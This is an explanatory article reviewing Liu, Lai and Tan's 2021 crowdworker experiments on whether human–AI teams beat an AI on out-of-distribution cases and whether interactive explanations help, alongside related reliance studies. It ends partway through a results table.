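# Human–AI complementarity on out-of-distribution examples: the study by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021)

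## What did Liu, Lai and Tan set out to test, and how?

Human–AI complementarity, which researchers also call complementary performance, occurs when a person working with an AI system makes more accurate decisions than either would alone. It is a stricter standard than human augmentation, which only requires the assisted person to do better than the unassisted one. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and 80% of the time with diagnostic software. The software has augmented the doctor, but if it is right 85% of the time by itself, there is no complementarity, because the hospital would get more accurate decisions from the software alone.

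Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran large randomized experiments to find out why complementarity is so hard to achieve. They suspected that researchers had tested people only on cases where the AI is strongest, and that the AI's explanations were too one-way to learn from. So they trained simple models on one kind of case, asked crowdworkers to judge both that kind and a kind the models had never seen, and let some of the crowdworkers experiment with the models' inputs. The human–AI teams came closer to the AI's accuracy on the unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones, but they never significantly beat it.

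### The puzzle

Augmentation is common. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares eight earlier studies in which an AI explained its predictions to people. In all eight, people did better with the AI's help than alone, but the AI did better still by itself. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI was right 87.0% of the time. In another, on guessing a person's income bracket, the figures were 65%, 73% and 75%.

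Liu and colleagues do not conclude that software should replace people. Law and ethics may require a human to make the final decision about bail or a diagnosis, however good the software is. Still, it is odd that adding a human, who thinks differently from the software, so reliably lowers overall performance.

The type of task may be part of the answer. Liu and colleagues borrow a distinction from Lai's earlier work between "emulating" tasks, where people define the right answer, such as labeling whether a photo shows a cat, and "discovering" tasks, where an outside event determines it, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime. People are far from perfect at discovering tasks, and an AI can pick up patterns that look wrong to them, which makes its advice hard to use well.

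Bansal and colleagues had a different explanation. In the earlier studies the AI was usually far more accurate than the people, who therefore probably got wrong nearly everything the AI got wrong, plus a lot more, and had few chances to catch its mistakes. Complementarity should be easier to find when the two are about equally accurate. To test this, they picked examples on which the AI's accuracy was close to that of unassisted people. The AI scored 84% on beer reviews and book reviews, where the task was to say whether the review was positive, and 65% on logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On all three tasks, teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

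Liu and colleagues point out limits to this comparable-accuracy hypothesis. A team's gain ultimately depends on whether the two partners make different mistakes. On book reviews, the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors, and the teams gained less. Even a weak partner could be useful if its errors were independent enough. Liu and colleagues add that nobody had defined how small a gap in accuracy counts as "comparable". They also note that judging the tone of a review is closer to emulating than discovering, so it was unclear whether the result would carry over to a task like predicting crime.

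### The objection to random splits

Liu and colleagues' own explanation starts with a routine practice in machine learning, which is to split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. The test cases therefore come from the same distribution as the training cases, so the patterns the model has learned mostly still hold. Experiments on human–AI teams had adopted this practice, so people were competing with the AI under the conditions most favourable to it.

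Outside the laboratory, people often apply models to cases that differ from the training data. A court might train a model on older defendants and then use it on teenagers. This distribution shift can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Test cases from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution examples, and those from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution examples. Liu and colleagues guessed that human intuition would be less affected by such a shift than the model, and that people would notice when the AI applied a pattern that no longer made sense.

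I think of this as two separate claims, though the paper runs them together.

It is hard to dispute that randomly splitting the data into training and test sets makes the AI look better than it would on unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan also expected people to lose less accuracy than the AI on such cases, but this had to be tested, because unfamiliar cases can be harder for people too.

From here they arrived at three research questions, each with an expected answer:

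1. **How does the type of distribution affect teams, compared with the AI alone?** They expected teams to trail the AI in-distribution, as in earlier work, and perhaps to overtake it out-of-distribution. Failing that, the gap should at least shrink.
2. **How does it affect people's agreement with the AI?** Agreement is the share of cases on which the person's answer matches the AI's. Appropriate agreement is the rate of matching when the AI is right, and overtrust is the rate when it is wrong. They expected both to be lower out-of-distribution.
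3. **What do interactive explanations do?** A static explanation is a fixed display of the features behind a prediction. An interactive one lets the user change the input and watch the prediction change. They expected interaction to improve decisions, reduce overtrust and make the AI seem more useful.

### Tasks, splits and model

Two of the three tasks are about crime. ICPSR, named after the archive that distributes the data, covers people arrested in the United States between 1990 and 2009. The task is to predict whether a defendant released before trial will violate the terms of release by being rearrested or failing to appear in court. After cleaning, the dataset had 40,551 defendants, with seven features each: gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, prior failure to appear and type of offense. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants and became well known through a ProPublica article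 on machine bias. Here the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The third task, BIOS, uses 205,360 short online biographies, and the goal is to identify whether the subject is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Liu and colleagues chose these five out of 29 professions because the AI tended to confuse them. They included BIOS because ordinary people have intuitions about jobs.

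To create a distribution shift, they split each dataset in two by a single attribute and trained the model on one side only. The attribute had to make sense to a human, which ruled out attributes such as the number of punctuation marks in a biography. They chose age for the two crime tasks and length for BIOS, with cut-offs that widened the gap in the AI's accuracy between the two sides. They used 70% of the in-distribution cases for training and 10% for tuning. The remaining 20% were available for testing, along with the cases from the other side of the split.

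The AI was a linear support vector machine, a basic model even for 2021. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features of a case, and bases its prediction on the total. For BIOS, the features are the words in the text. Liu and colleagues chose this model because it was easy to explain, and it was still more accurate than people on familiar cases.

For the experiments, they drew 180 in-distribution and 180 out-of-distribution examples per task, so that several people would judge each one. Liu (2024), in *Empowering Humans with Machines*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study, gives the AI's accuracy on these pools:

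| Task | Out-of-distribution cases | AI accuracy, in-distribution | AI accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Defendants under 25 | 67.2% | 56.1% |
| COMPAS | Defendants under 26 | 66.1% | 56.7% |
| BIOS | Biographies under 281 characters | 83.9% | 76.7% |

The test data had equal numbers of each outcome, so guessing would score 50% on the crime tasks. The AI did not do much better than that on young defendants.

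The accuracy gap between people and the AI also varies across the tasks, which is relevant to the comparable-accuracy hypothesis. On in-distribution examples, unassisted people were less accurate than the AI by 7.5 percentage points on ICPSR, 5.5 on COMPAS and 20.6 on BIOS. The first two gaps are similar to the gap of about 7 points on Bansal and colleagues' LSAT questions.

### Six kinds of help

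Each participant completed a short training phase and then a prediction phase, in which their performance was measured. Liu and colleagues varied the help participants received in each phase and named each condition with the type of training help before a slash and the type of prediction help after it. They call help during the prediction phase real-time assistance.

| Condition | Training phase | Prediction phase | Median time, ICPSR |
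|---|---|---|---|
| None/None | Two examples, no AI | No AI | 3 min 5 s |
| Static/None | Static explanations | No AI | 7 min 42 s |
| Static/Static | Static explanations | Static explanations | 7 min 53 s |
| Interactive/None | Interactive explanations | No AI | 10 min 47 s |
| Interactive/Static | Interactive explanations | Static explanations | 11 min 18 s |
| Interactive/Interactive | Interactive explanations | Interactive explanations | 14 min 5 s |

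None/None measures people alone. In Static/None and Interactive/None, people had learned from the AI but could not see its predictions while making the decisions that counted, so "team" is an imprecise term for them. "Overtrust" is even less accurate in all three conditions, because someone who could not see the AI's prediction for an example might make the same mistake but could not be trusting that prediction. No condition showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the design can compare kinds of explanation but cannot separate the effect of a static explanation from the effect of seeing the prediction. Liu, Lai and Tan refer readers to earlier studies for that comparison.

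Before the main experiments, 15 students at the University of Colorado Boulder tried the system over Zoom and reasoned aloud as they used it. Each did both the ICPSR and BIOS tasks, one with static and the other with interactive explanations. Some of the model's patterns confused them. One participant could not see why a violent offense should count toward "will not violate", and another overruled the AI because drug offenses seemed minor. Based on these sessions and further trials online, Liu, Lai and Tan added a video demonstration of the interactive tool and reduced the number of training examples, since ten took people too long.

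The main experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each condition had 216 participants, for a total of 1,296 per task, and nobody could take part twice. Participants lived in the United States, had a 99% approval rate on past work and earned $11.31 an hour on average. Liu and colleagues chose the sample size to give a 95% chance of detecting a small effect. A judge working with the same model might do better or worse than these crowdworkers.

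### One participant, and how to score them

A participant assigned to Static/Static on ICPSR reads the instructions and must answer some questions about them correctly before going on to six training profiles. Each profile shows a defendant's seven features, colored by whether they push the model toward or away from "will violate". The participant makes a guess, learns what the defendant did, and takes a short quiz on which features pushed which way. In one example, the correct answers are a prior failure to appear (toward a violation) and being Black (away from it). Liu and colleagues kept race and gender in the model to see how people would use them, but say that a deployed system should leave them out.

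Next, participants each judge 20 new defendants while seeing the AI's prediction and the colored features. Ten defendants are 25 or older and ten are younger, drawn at random from the two pools. Participants with static assistance are not warned that the model's training data included no one under 25. In a final survey, participants estimate how many answers they and the AI each got right, name the three features that mattered most, and say whether the AI influenced their decisions.

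Suppose the participant gets six right in each group of ten, while the AI gets seven of the older defendants right and five of the younger ones. The participant's accuracy is 60% for both groups. The study's main measure is accuracy gain, the participant's accuracy minus the AI's on the same examples, which here is −10 percentage points for the older group and +10 for the younger. This measure corrects for chance differences between the examples each participant sees, and it shows whether the person beat the AI, which is the question of complementarity.

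Raw accuracy can fall while accuracy gain, the human's accuracy minus the AI's, rises. On ICPSR, unassisted people scored 60.9% in-distribution and 55.9% out-of-distribution, where the defendants were young. The AI's accuracy on the examples they saw fell further, from 68.4% to 55.0%, so their accuracy gain rose from −7.5 to +0.9 points, though the last figure is not significantly different from zero.

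The measure has a catch, though, which a little arithmetic brings out. When there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong prediction always gains a point and overruling a right one always loses it. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *g* is appropriate agreement and *o* is overtrust, then:

accuracy gain = (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) − *a*(1 − *g*)

Suppose a person with no insight overrules the AI on a random 30% of cases, so that *g* and *o* are both 0.7. If the AI's accuracy is 67.2%, as on the older ICPSR defendants, this person ends up 10.3 points behind it. If it is 56.1%, as on the younger ones, they end up only 3.7 points behind. The gap shrinks by more than six points just because fewer of the AI's predictions are correct. Even people who cannot spot the AI's mistakes should therefore show a smaller gap out-of-distribution, so evidence that they can spot them has to come from something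 else, such as a difference between *g* and *o*.

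## Did human–AI teams do better on out-of-distribution examples?

Human–AI teams did better on out-of-distribution examples relative to the AI. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between people and the AI was smaller on these examples in nearly every condition, but no team significantly beat the AI. On the two crime tasks, unassisted people were less accurate on out-of-distribution examples than on familiar ones, and the gap shrank because the AI's accuracy fell even more.

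The simplest comparison uses the people who had no help at all:

| Task | Type of example | AI alone | People alone | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | In-distribution | 68.4% | 60.9% | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Out-of-distribution | 55.0% | 55.9% | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | In-distribution | 65.5% | 60.0% | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Out-of-distribution | 56.1% | 54.5% | −1.6 |
| BIOS | In-distribution | 84.1% | 63.5% | −20.6 |
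| BIOS | Out-of-distribution | 76.6% | 68.4% | −8.2 |

Liu, Lai and Tan had expected human intuition to hold up when the cases changed. On BIOS it did, and people did better on short biographies than on long ones. On the crime tasks, people's accuracy fell by 5.0 and 5.5 percentage points, and the AI's fell by 13.4 and 9.4. But guessing scores 50% on these tasks, and people started closer to that level, so the AI had more accuracy to lose. On ICPSR, people lost a little under half of their lead over guessing, while the AI lost nearly three-quarters. On COMPAS, the losses were similar, at 55% for people and 61% for the AI. The evidence that people cope better than the model with unfamiliar defendants therefore comes mostly from ICPSR.

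### What the significance tests found

On in-distribution examples, people were significantly less accurate than the AI in all six conditions of all three tasks, which matches the earlier research. On out-of-distribution BIOS examples, they were also significantly less accurate than the AI in every condition.

The results were closer on the crime tasks. In their submitted manuscript, Liu and colleagues list positive out-of-distribution gains in four of the six ICPSR conditions and one of the six COMPAS conditions, none of them statistically significant. In three of those five, participants could not see the AI's predictions while making their decisions, so even a significant gain would have meant that people, rather than human–AI teams, had outperformed the AI. Liu and colleagues write in the introduction that teams "can occasionally outperform AI" on such examples, but this is true only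 of the raw averages.

A non-significant result doesn't show that people and the AI were equally good. Each condition produced 2,160 out-of-distribution judgments. If people's answers differed from the AI's on about 30% of them, the margin of error on the accuracy gain is a little over plus or minus two percentage points. A gain of two or three points on young ICPSR defendants would be compatible with the data.

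The tests of whether the gap narrowed gave clearer results. According to the manuscript's text, the gap narrowed significantly in every condition on BIOS and COMPAS, and in every condition except Static/None on ICPSR. However, the caption of the COMPAS chart, which Liu repeats in the dissertation, contradicts the text by listing None/None, the people without help, as an exception. None/None on COMPAS had the smallest narrowing of the three unassisted groups, at 3.9 points, so the caption is at least plausible.

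These results count against Bansal and colleagues' comparable-accuracy hypothesis. On young ICPSR defendants, people and the AI were less than one percentage point apart in accuracy, but complementarity still did not appear. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparable accuracy alone is not enough for complementarity.

Suppose a person and an AI are each right 55% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on about 30% of cases, both are wrong on about 20%, and they disagree on the remaining half. A person who has no idea which answer to believe when they disagree will pick the right one half of the time, so the team will also be right 55% of the time. To do better, the person needs some clue about who is more likely to be right in a particular case. Bansal and colleagues' participants could see how confident the AI was, whereas the static assistance in Liu, Lai and Tan's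 study consisted of a predicted label and highlighted features.

### How much of the narrowing is arithmetic?

The formula for accuracy gain shows that the gap shrinks when the AI gets worse, even if people have no insight into its mistakes. How much of the narrowing does this leave unexplained?

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) build a general framework that sorts decisions in the same way, by whether the person followed the AI and whether the AI was right. They warn that accuracy can rise because people follow the AI more often, even if they get no better at judging its advice. A change in the AI's own accuracy can also change the accuracy of the final decisions without any change in that ability.

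If a person disagrees with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, the formula reduces to *d*(1 − 2*a*), where *d* is the rate of disagreement and *a* is the AI's accuracy. On ICPSR, the AI's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0%. If *d* is 30%, as in the earlier example, that fall changes the gain from −11 to −3 points. This improvement of 8 points requires no better judgement from the person, and it is close to the 8.4-point improvement of the unassisted people in the study.

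The match is somewhat misleading, because a 30% rate puts this person further behind in-distribution than the real people were. A rate of about 20% reproduces their actual in-distribution gain of −7.5 points and predicts a gain of −2.0 out-of-distribution, where the actual gain was +0.9. On this estimate, arithmetic accounts for about 5.5 points of the narrowing on ICPSR and leaves about three unexplained. The same calculation for COMPAS predicts −2.2 out-of-distribution, where the actual gain was −1.6, so arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the narrowing there.

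BIOS needs a different formula because it has five possible answers. Someone who rejects the AI's wrong answer of "surgeon" may go on to choose "teacher" when the right answer is "physician". The first term of the original formula counts every wrong answer that the person rejects, so it now needs an extra factor, *c*, for the chance that they then find the right one:

accuracy gain = (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c* − *a*(1 − *g*)

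If people choose at random among the other four professions, *c* is 0.25. With appropriate agreement (*g*) and overtrust (*o*) both at 0.7, the AI's drop in accuracy from 84.1% to 76.6% narrows the gap by less than 3 points. Even if *c* were 1, the gap would narrow by only 4.5 points. It actually narrowed by 12.4 points, 4.9 of which came from people being more accurate on short biographies. It isn't clear why they were more accurate, though Liu and colleagues mention that length may be correlated with other differences in the texts.

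### Did people spot the AI's mistakes?

Liu and colleagues recognize that the gap could shrink just because the AI got worse, so they looked at how often people's answers matched the AI's, separately for its right and wrong predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the same separation because overall accuracy hides how people respond to the AI's errors.

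The table shows how agreement on out-of-distribution examples compared with agreement on in-distribution ones:

| Measure | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | Lower in all six conditions | Lower in four of six | Slightly higher, but significantly so only in Static/Static |
| Appropriate agreement (AI right) | Lower in all except None/None | No significant difference | Generally higher |
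| Overtrust (AI wrong) | Lower in all six conditions | Lower in three of six | No significant difference, except in None/None |

Liu and colleagues explain the results differently for each task. On ICPSR, they attribute the narrower gap to lower overtrust, meaning that people repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes. On BIOS, they attribute it to higher appropriate agreement. They suggest that people feel more confident after reading a longer biography and so overrule correct predictions more often. On COMPAS, they say, people seem to have agreed less with the AI on young defendants without being able to recognize when it was right.

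Lower overtrust is weak evidence of insight by itself, because a person can achieve it by disagreeing with everything. On ICPSR, appropriate agreement also fell in most conditions, which offset some of the gain from lower overtrust. Agreeing with the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong would indicate insight. On ICPSR and COMPAS, this difference was significant in most conditions out-of-distribution, but not in-distribution. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people can offer complementary insights into the AI's mistakes.

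But overtrust on ICPSR also fell in None/None, where people never saw the AI's answers, during training or afterwards, so they can't have been detecting its mistakes. Their own mistakes overlapped less with the AI's when the defendants were young.

This could happen if people and the model both treat a long criminal record as a warning sign. They would then both be wrong about older defendants who have long records but stay out of trouble. If few young defendants have long records, people and the model would share fewer of these mistakes on them, even though nobody has noticed anything about the model. The explanation for BIOS has the same weakness. In the submitted manuscript, appropriate agreement on short biographies was also higher in None/None, where an overconfident reader had no AI predictions to overrule.

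Less overlap in mistakes is still useful, because a team can only outperform its better member if the two make mistakes on different cases. But the person also has to keep their own answer when the AI is wrong and defer to it when it is right. If people could do this with young defendants, those who saw the AI's predictions should have been more accurate than those who didn't, but the differences in accuracy between conditions were not significant on either crime task.

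The study could not settle the matter directly, because it never recorded what assisted participants would have answered alone. Later researchers have based their measures on that unassisted answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches to it. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone is not over-relying by this definition, but would still add to Liu and colleagues' measure of overtrust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also assumes that researchers know what the person predicted before seeing the AI's prediction, so that they can compare the team with the best possible combination of the two.

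Asking people for their own answer first also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions don't include an independent human judgement before the AI gives its prediction. Liu and colleagues' design is closer to how people would use such a system, but it makes the agreement rates harder to interpret.

The agreement tests also changed between versions of the paper. The manuscript reports significantly lower overtrust on young COMPAS defendants in five of the six conditions, while the published article reports this in three. For unassisted people on ICPSR, the manuscript reports a highly significant fall in appropriate agreement, which the published article does not find. Both versions report lower overtrust on ICPSR, which is the most robust of these results.

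### How the choice of examples shaped the result

Liu and colleagues looked for a distribution shift that would lower the AI's accuracy, so that they could see whether people responded differently. Splitting ICPSR by gender lowered accuracy by only about one point, and splitting the biographies by gender lowered it by three, so they rejected both. For age on ICPSR, they compared several ways of dividing the defendants, including one that trained the model on people aged 25 to 36 and tested it on everyone younger or older. They kept the division with the largest drop.

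This is a sensible design for a first experiment, but it limits how far the results generalize to other distribution shifts. A court that trained a model on men and used it on women would also be applying it out-of-distribution. If the model hardly got worse on women, there would be little reason to expect the gap between it and the judges to narrow.

The choice of random seed is harder to defend. A seed is the number that determines which cases a computer draws at random. Liu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they tried five seeds when drawing the 180 in-distribution and 180 out-of-distribution examples for each task, and kept the one with the largest difference in AI accuracy between the two groups.

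With only 180 cases in a group, a model that is right 65% of the time overall could easily score 61% or 69% by chance. If the five draws were independent, keeping the most extreme one would add about six points, on average, to the AI's apparent drop on the crime tasks. The drops in the chosen groups were about eleven points on ICPSR and nine on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues report that the ICPSR in-distribution sample was easier for the AI than the full test set, which made the drop larger.

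The people judged the same lucky sample, so it affected their scores too, and not all of those six points carry over to the accuracy gain. At a disagreement rate of 20%, the six points become slightly more than two points of extra narrowing under the formula. That would not erase the result on ICPSR, but it would be more than half of the 3.9 points on COMPAS. Having many participants doesn't remove the effect of a lucky sample. Each example received about 12 judgments per condition, so the study measured people's performance on these 360 cases well, but it provides less evidence about results on a new sample of defendants.

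Another objection is that the boundary between the groups is too sharp. A 24-year-old ICPSR defendant counts as out-of-distribution and a 25-year-old does not, though the two may be otherwise nearly identical. Real shifts are often gradual. Liu and colleagues accept this, but reply that a continuous range would be difficult to study in an experiment, and that cases very close to the training data may not be interesting. They call their design a reasonable first attempt. A clean split probably makes any effect easier to find, but it can't show how far a case has to be from the training data before the gap between people and the AI starts to narrow.

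Young defendants were unfamiliar to the AI, but they were also harder for people to judge, which Liu and colleagues describe as a side effect of the split. It is therefore unclear whether people narrowed the gap with the AI because the cases were unfamiliar to it or because young defendants are hard for anyone to predict. An experiment could separate these explanations by training a second model on young defendants and testing people with both models on the same cases, so that only the model's training differed.

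The participants were crowdworkers, not judges, and they were right about young defendants only about 55% of the time, so they had little knowledge to add to the AI's. Liu and colleagues answer that the workers still did better than guessing, and that the AI was hardly more accurate than they were, so teams needed only a small improvement to outperform it. They also point out that Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers achieved complementarity on law school admission questions despite scoring only about 58% alone. This is a fair reply to the claim that crowdworkers can never complement an AI, but it doesn't tell us how judges would do, since they might know things about young defendants that neither the crowdworkers nor the model had learned.

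## Did interactive explanations help people use the AI?

People with interactive explanations were not significantly more accurate than people with static ones, and they did not repeat significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes. Liu and colleagues had hoped that experimenting with the AI, instead of only reading its explanations, would help people tell which of its predictions to reject, which they must do to outperform it. People with interactive explanations did find the AI's help more useful, but only on the crime tasks.

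### How the consoles worked

Liu and colleagues based their case for interactive explanations partly on work in the social sciences. They cite Lombrozo, who describes an explanation as a by-product of an exchange between two people, and Miller, who argues that people pass on explanations through conversation. With colored highlights alone, a participant can see that a prior failure to appear counted toward "will violate" but can't ask what the AI would have predicted without it.

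On the crime tasks, the interactive console placed the defendant's profile next to a copy that participants could edit. They could move sliders for age, prior arrests and prior convictions, or pick a different gender, race, offense type or history of failing to appear, and see how the prediction changed. A table listed the weight of every feature, which the static version left out. On BIOS, participants could click any word to delete it and click again to restore it. They could also choose how many words to highlight and search a table of every word's weight, whereas the static version highlighted only the ten most important words.

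Suppose the model predicts "will violate" whenever a defendant's weighted features add up to more than zero, and one defendant's total is 0.3. If changing "prior failure to appear" from yes to no lowers the total by 0.8, the prediction flips. Removing one prior arrest might lower the total by only 0.1, which leaves the prediction the same. The static display colors both features as pushing toward a violation, but a participant using the console can see that only the first change flips the prediction.

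This discovery is only about the model, though. The participant still doesn't know whether a missed court date means as much for a 19-year-old as it did for the older defendants in the training data. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive interfaces improved people's understanding of a model. But to make better decisions, people also have to notice where the model's pattern is wrong.

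In the pilot sessions, participants either left the console alone unless prompted or played with it for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used it on the first few examples to learn where the AI's predictions changed, and felt no need for it after that. In response, Liu and colleagues added a reminder of how many cases each participant had used the console on. If many of the crowdworkers in the main experiments still ignored the console, the averages would understate any effect on those who used it.

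### Accuracy and overtrust

The table compares people who had interactive explanations with people who had static ones:

| Measure | ICPSR | COMPAS | BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overtrust | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Found real-time assistance useful | More often | More often | No significant difference |
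| Found training useful | No significant difference | More often | No significant difference |

On the crime tasks, even seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to accuracy. On BIOS, people who saw the predictions were more accurate than people who didn't, except that on short biographies, Interactive/Static was not significantly better than None/None. The AI was much better than unassisted people at this task, so following it more often improved their accuracy. The console did not significantly improve accuracy further.

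The experiments could have missed a small effect, because the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two conditions is about three percentage points. The console might have raised or lowered accuracy by a point or two.

In the ICPSR results, overtrust was not significantly higher in Interactive/Interactive than in Static/Static, and it did not differ significantly between Interactive/None and Static/None. Interactive/Interactive did have the highest overtrust of all six conditions, for both older and younger defendants, which may be why summaries of the study sometimes say that interactive explanations made people rely more on the AI.

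The significant differences were between people who could see the AI's predictions while deciding and people who couldn't. On young ICPSR defendants, for example, overtrust was lower in None/None and Interactive/None than in all three conditions with real-time assistance. Similarly, in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people who received no AI suggestions matched the AI's wrong answers less often than people who did. This is unsurprising, since seeing a wrong prediction can lead people to make a mistake.

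### Why did the AI seem more useful?

On both crime tasks, people in Interactive/Interactive were significantly more likely than people in Static/Static to call the real-time assistance useful. On COMPAS, people in Interactive/Static were too, even though they had the same display as the Static/Static group while making their decisions. Experimenting with the AI during training apparently changed their later opinion of it.

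Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting crime is unfamiliar to most people and that the console may have made it seem easier. The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, because the console raised them on the two tasks where real-time assistance made no clear difference to accuracy, but not on BIOS, where assistance did make a difference.

Bansal and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between how useful people found the AI's help and how accurate they were. On beer reviews, 57% of participants found the help useful when it consisted of a recommendation and a confidence score. This rose to 70% when the display also highlighted a convincing phrase that one of the researchers had chosen to support the AI's answer, plus one for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. Accuracy did not significantly improve. The researchers did not test the difference in ratings for significance, but ratings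 were also higher with explanations on the other two tasks.

People also took longer with interactive explanations, a median of 12 minutes across the three tasks compared with 7 minutes without them. The 7-minute figure includes people who had no AI at all, so the interactive explanations may not account for the whole difference. The extra time did not lead to significantly better decisions, though it may have had benefits that the main measures missed, such as a better understanding of the model.

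### Did the console reinforce people's biases?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement may be because interactive explanations lead people to fixate on demographic features, and so reinforce their biases. They base this on the final survey, in which participants in the crime tasks named the features they considered most important. On ICPSR, people who had used interactive explanations named age and offense type more often than people with static ones, and prior convictions less often. On COMPAS, they named race and sex more often and the degree of the charge less often. All of these differences were significant.

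I don't think the survey can support much of this, because it recorded what people said mattered to them, which may not be what influenced their decisions. In the pilot sessions, most participants avoided mentioning sensitive features such as race. People who had just watched predictions change as they edited a defendant's race may have been more willing to name it, or may have been reporting what they had learned about the model.

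The COMPAS result is also ambiguous because race was one of the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending in the data, along with prior crimes and age. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that naming race might be justified to some extent. They also write that interactive users were less likely to identify the features that matter statistically. This fits the ICPSR results, where those features were prior failure to appear, prior arrests and prior convictions, and interactive users named each of them less often. It fits the significant changes on COMPAS less well, because interactive users named race more often, and the feature they named less often, the degree of the charge, was not among the top three.

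When participants overruled the AI on ICPSR, those in Interactive/Interactive were wrong more often than those in Interactive/None. The paper's introduction includes this result without a caveat, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not have isolated the effect of interaction, because both groups trained with the console and only one could see the AI's predictions afterwards.

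### Do explanations help people or just persuade them?

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help at all, which Liu and colleagues' design could not show. They recruited 1,626 people and compared several kinds of explanation with a display of only the AI's recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the simple display and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation.

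This small difference is the net result of two larger ones. On beer reviews and law school admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because the explanations made its advice more convincing in general. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task without help, which may have made them harder to persuade.

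Recent experiments mostly agree that explanations make people follow the AI more, but they disagree about the cost:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when a language model explained them in neutral terms than when they saw the prediction alone. Their accuracy did not significantly change.
- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. This is a better outcome than Bansal and colleagues', but the researchers warn that it doesn't show people could tell good advice from bad.
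- In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people accept more of the AI's wrong answers, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect.

Information about how the AI has done on similar cases might help people reject bad advice. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tried this with 26 people who reasoned aloud as they worked. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half sorted biographies into the same five professions as in BIOS. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone and then judged them again with an AI. For eight of the cases, they saw how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

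| Task | No AI | AI with features | AI with examples | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With examples, the human–AI teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. When the AI had been wrong about both of the similar cases, participants took this as a warning and often overruled the AI. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right only about 60% of the time, so participants weren't just copying. A what-if console can't reveal such mistakes, because it shows what the AI would predict for an imaginary defendant, and nobody knows what that defendant would have done.

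Chen and colleagues rightly call their numbers exploratory. Each task had only 13 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, and they had already seen each case once before the AI helped them. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, which favors any explanation that helps people reject wrong predictions. They compared each kind of explanation with no AI, but did not test whether the teams significantly beat the AI alone. The results are promising enough to justify a larger experiment.

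### Correcting the AI and talking to it

Perhaps people need to do more than edit an input. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. To teach participants when to trust the AI, the study had most of them "debug" it on eight other reviews between two rounds of ten. They corrected its word highlights, said whether its prediction was right and received feedback.

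Participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%, although the overall changes in reliance were not significant. In the debugging phase, He and colleagues had set the AI's accuracy at only 50% to encourage a critical attitude. Participants may have learned that the AI was unreliable without learning which of its predictions to doubt. This hurts their accuracy when the AI is better at the task than they are.

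*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanations. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw the advice without an explanation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a what-if tool like Liu and colleagues'. Two more groups got the same explanations through a chatbot with preset questions, and one of these chatbots steered people toward the features they had considered important. The last group could type questions to an assistant built on GPT-4.

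| Explanation | Final agreement with AI | Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steering chatbot | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

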